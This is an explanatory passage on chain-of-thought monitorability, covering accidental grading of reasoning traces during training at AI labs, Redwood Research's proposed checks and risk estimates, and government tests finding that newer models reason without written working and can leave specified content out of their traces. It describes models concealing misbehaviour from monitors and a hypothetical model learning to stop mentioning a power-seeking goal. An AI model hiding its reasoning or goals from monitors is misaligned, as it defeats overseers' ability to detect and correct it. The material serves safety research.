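A consistency reward depends on the trace. In its 2025 summary, OpenAI strongly recommended that developers of frontier reasoning models avoid strong direct supervision of traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, more mildly asked developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The studies of consistency rewards mostly used small open models, for which less is at stake. A laboratory that monitors its models' traces for misconduct would have to weigh the benefit of answers that better match the traces against the risk of making its monitor less effective.

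A developer could try applying the consistency reward only to the explanation that users see and leaving the private trace alone. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest supervising only part of the trace. But research on output penalties indicates that rewarding the visible explanation would also change the trace unless developers took further steps to prevent it.

Laboratories that meant to keep reasoning traces out of the reward did not always succeed. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error of this kind had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes.

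Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance of finding at least one in such a sample would be above 99.9%, but if only 0.01% were affected, it would be about 1%. Another suggestion is to change only the trace and check whether the reward changes. This works better for rare errors because a program can run the check on any number of episodes.

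OpenAI later found that some of its graders had read traces during the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely, because access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also graded traces deliberately in experiments, and various amounts of this training did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to trace grading than the training of any released model had.

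Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Its author estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the discovery would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements that a general score would miss. Suppose a model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be only 15 responses per million, but a frontier training run is so large that they might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The author considers this possible but unlikely, at around 3%, and also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, since output penalties and training on earlier models' text may do more harm.

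OpenAI no longer relies on traces alone. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that uses activation probes first, then a model that reviews the behaviour, then an investigating agent, and finally people.

Traces may also become less informative without any pressure from a checker. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what they write in their traces. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It also found that models better at predicting text can solve harder problems without writing a trace. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects traces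 to become harder to monitor as models improve. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's traces reveal less about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

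Two of the institute's results bear directly on concealment. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best model tested could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show that models leave things out on their own.

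The result on mathematics matters more for consistency rewards because it suggests that fewer problems now require a policy to reason in writing before answering.
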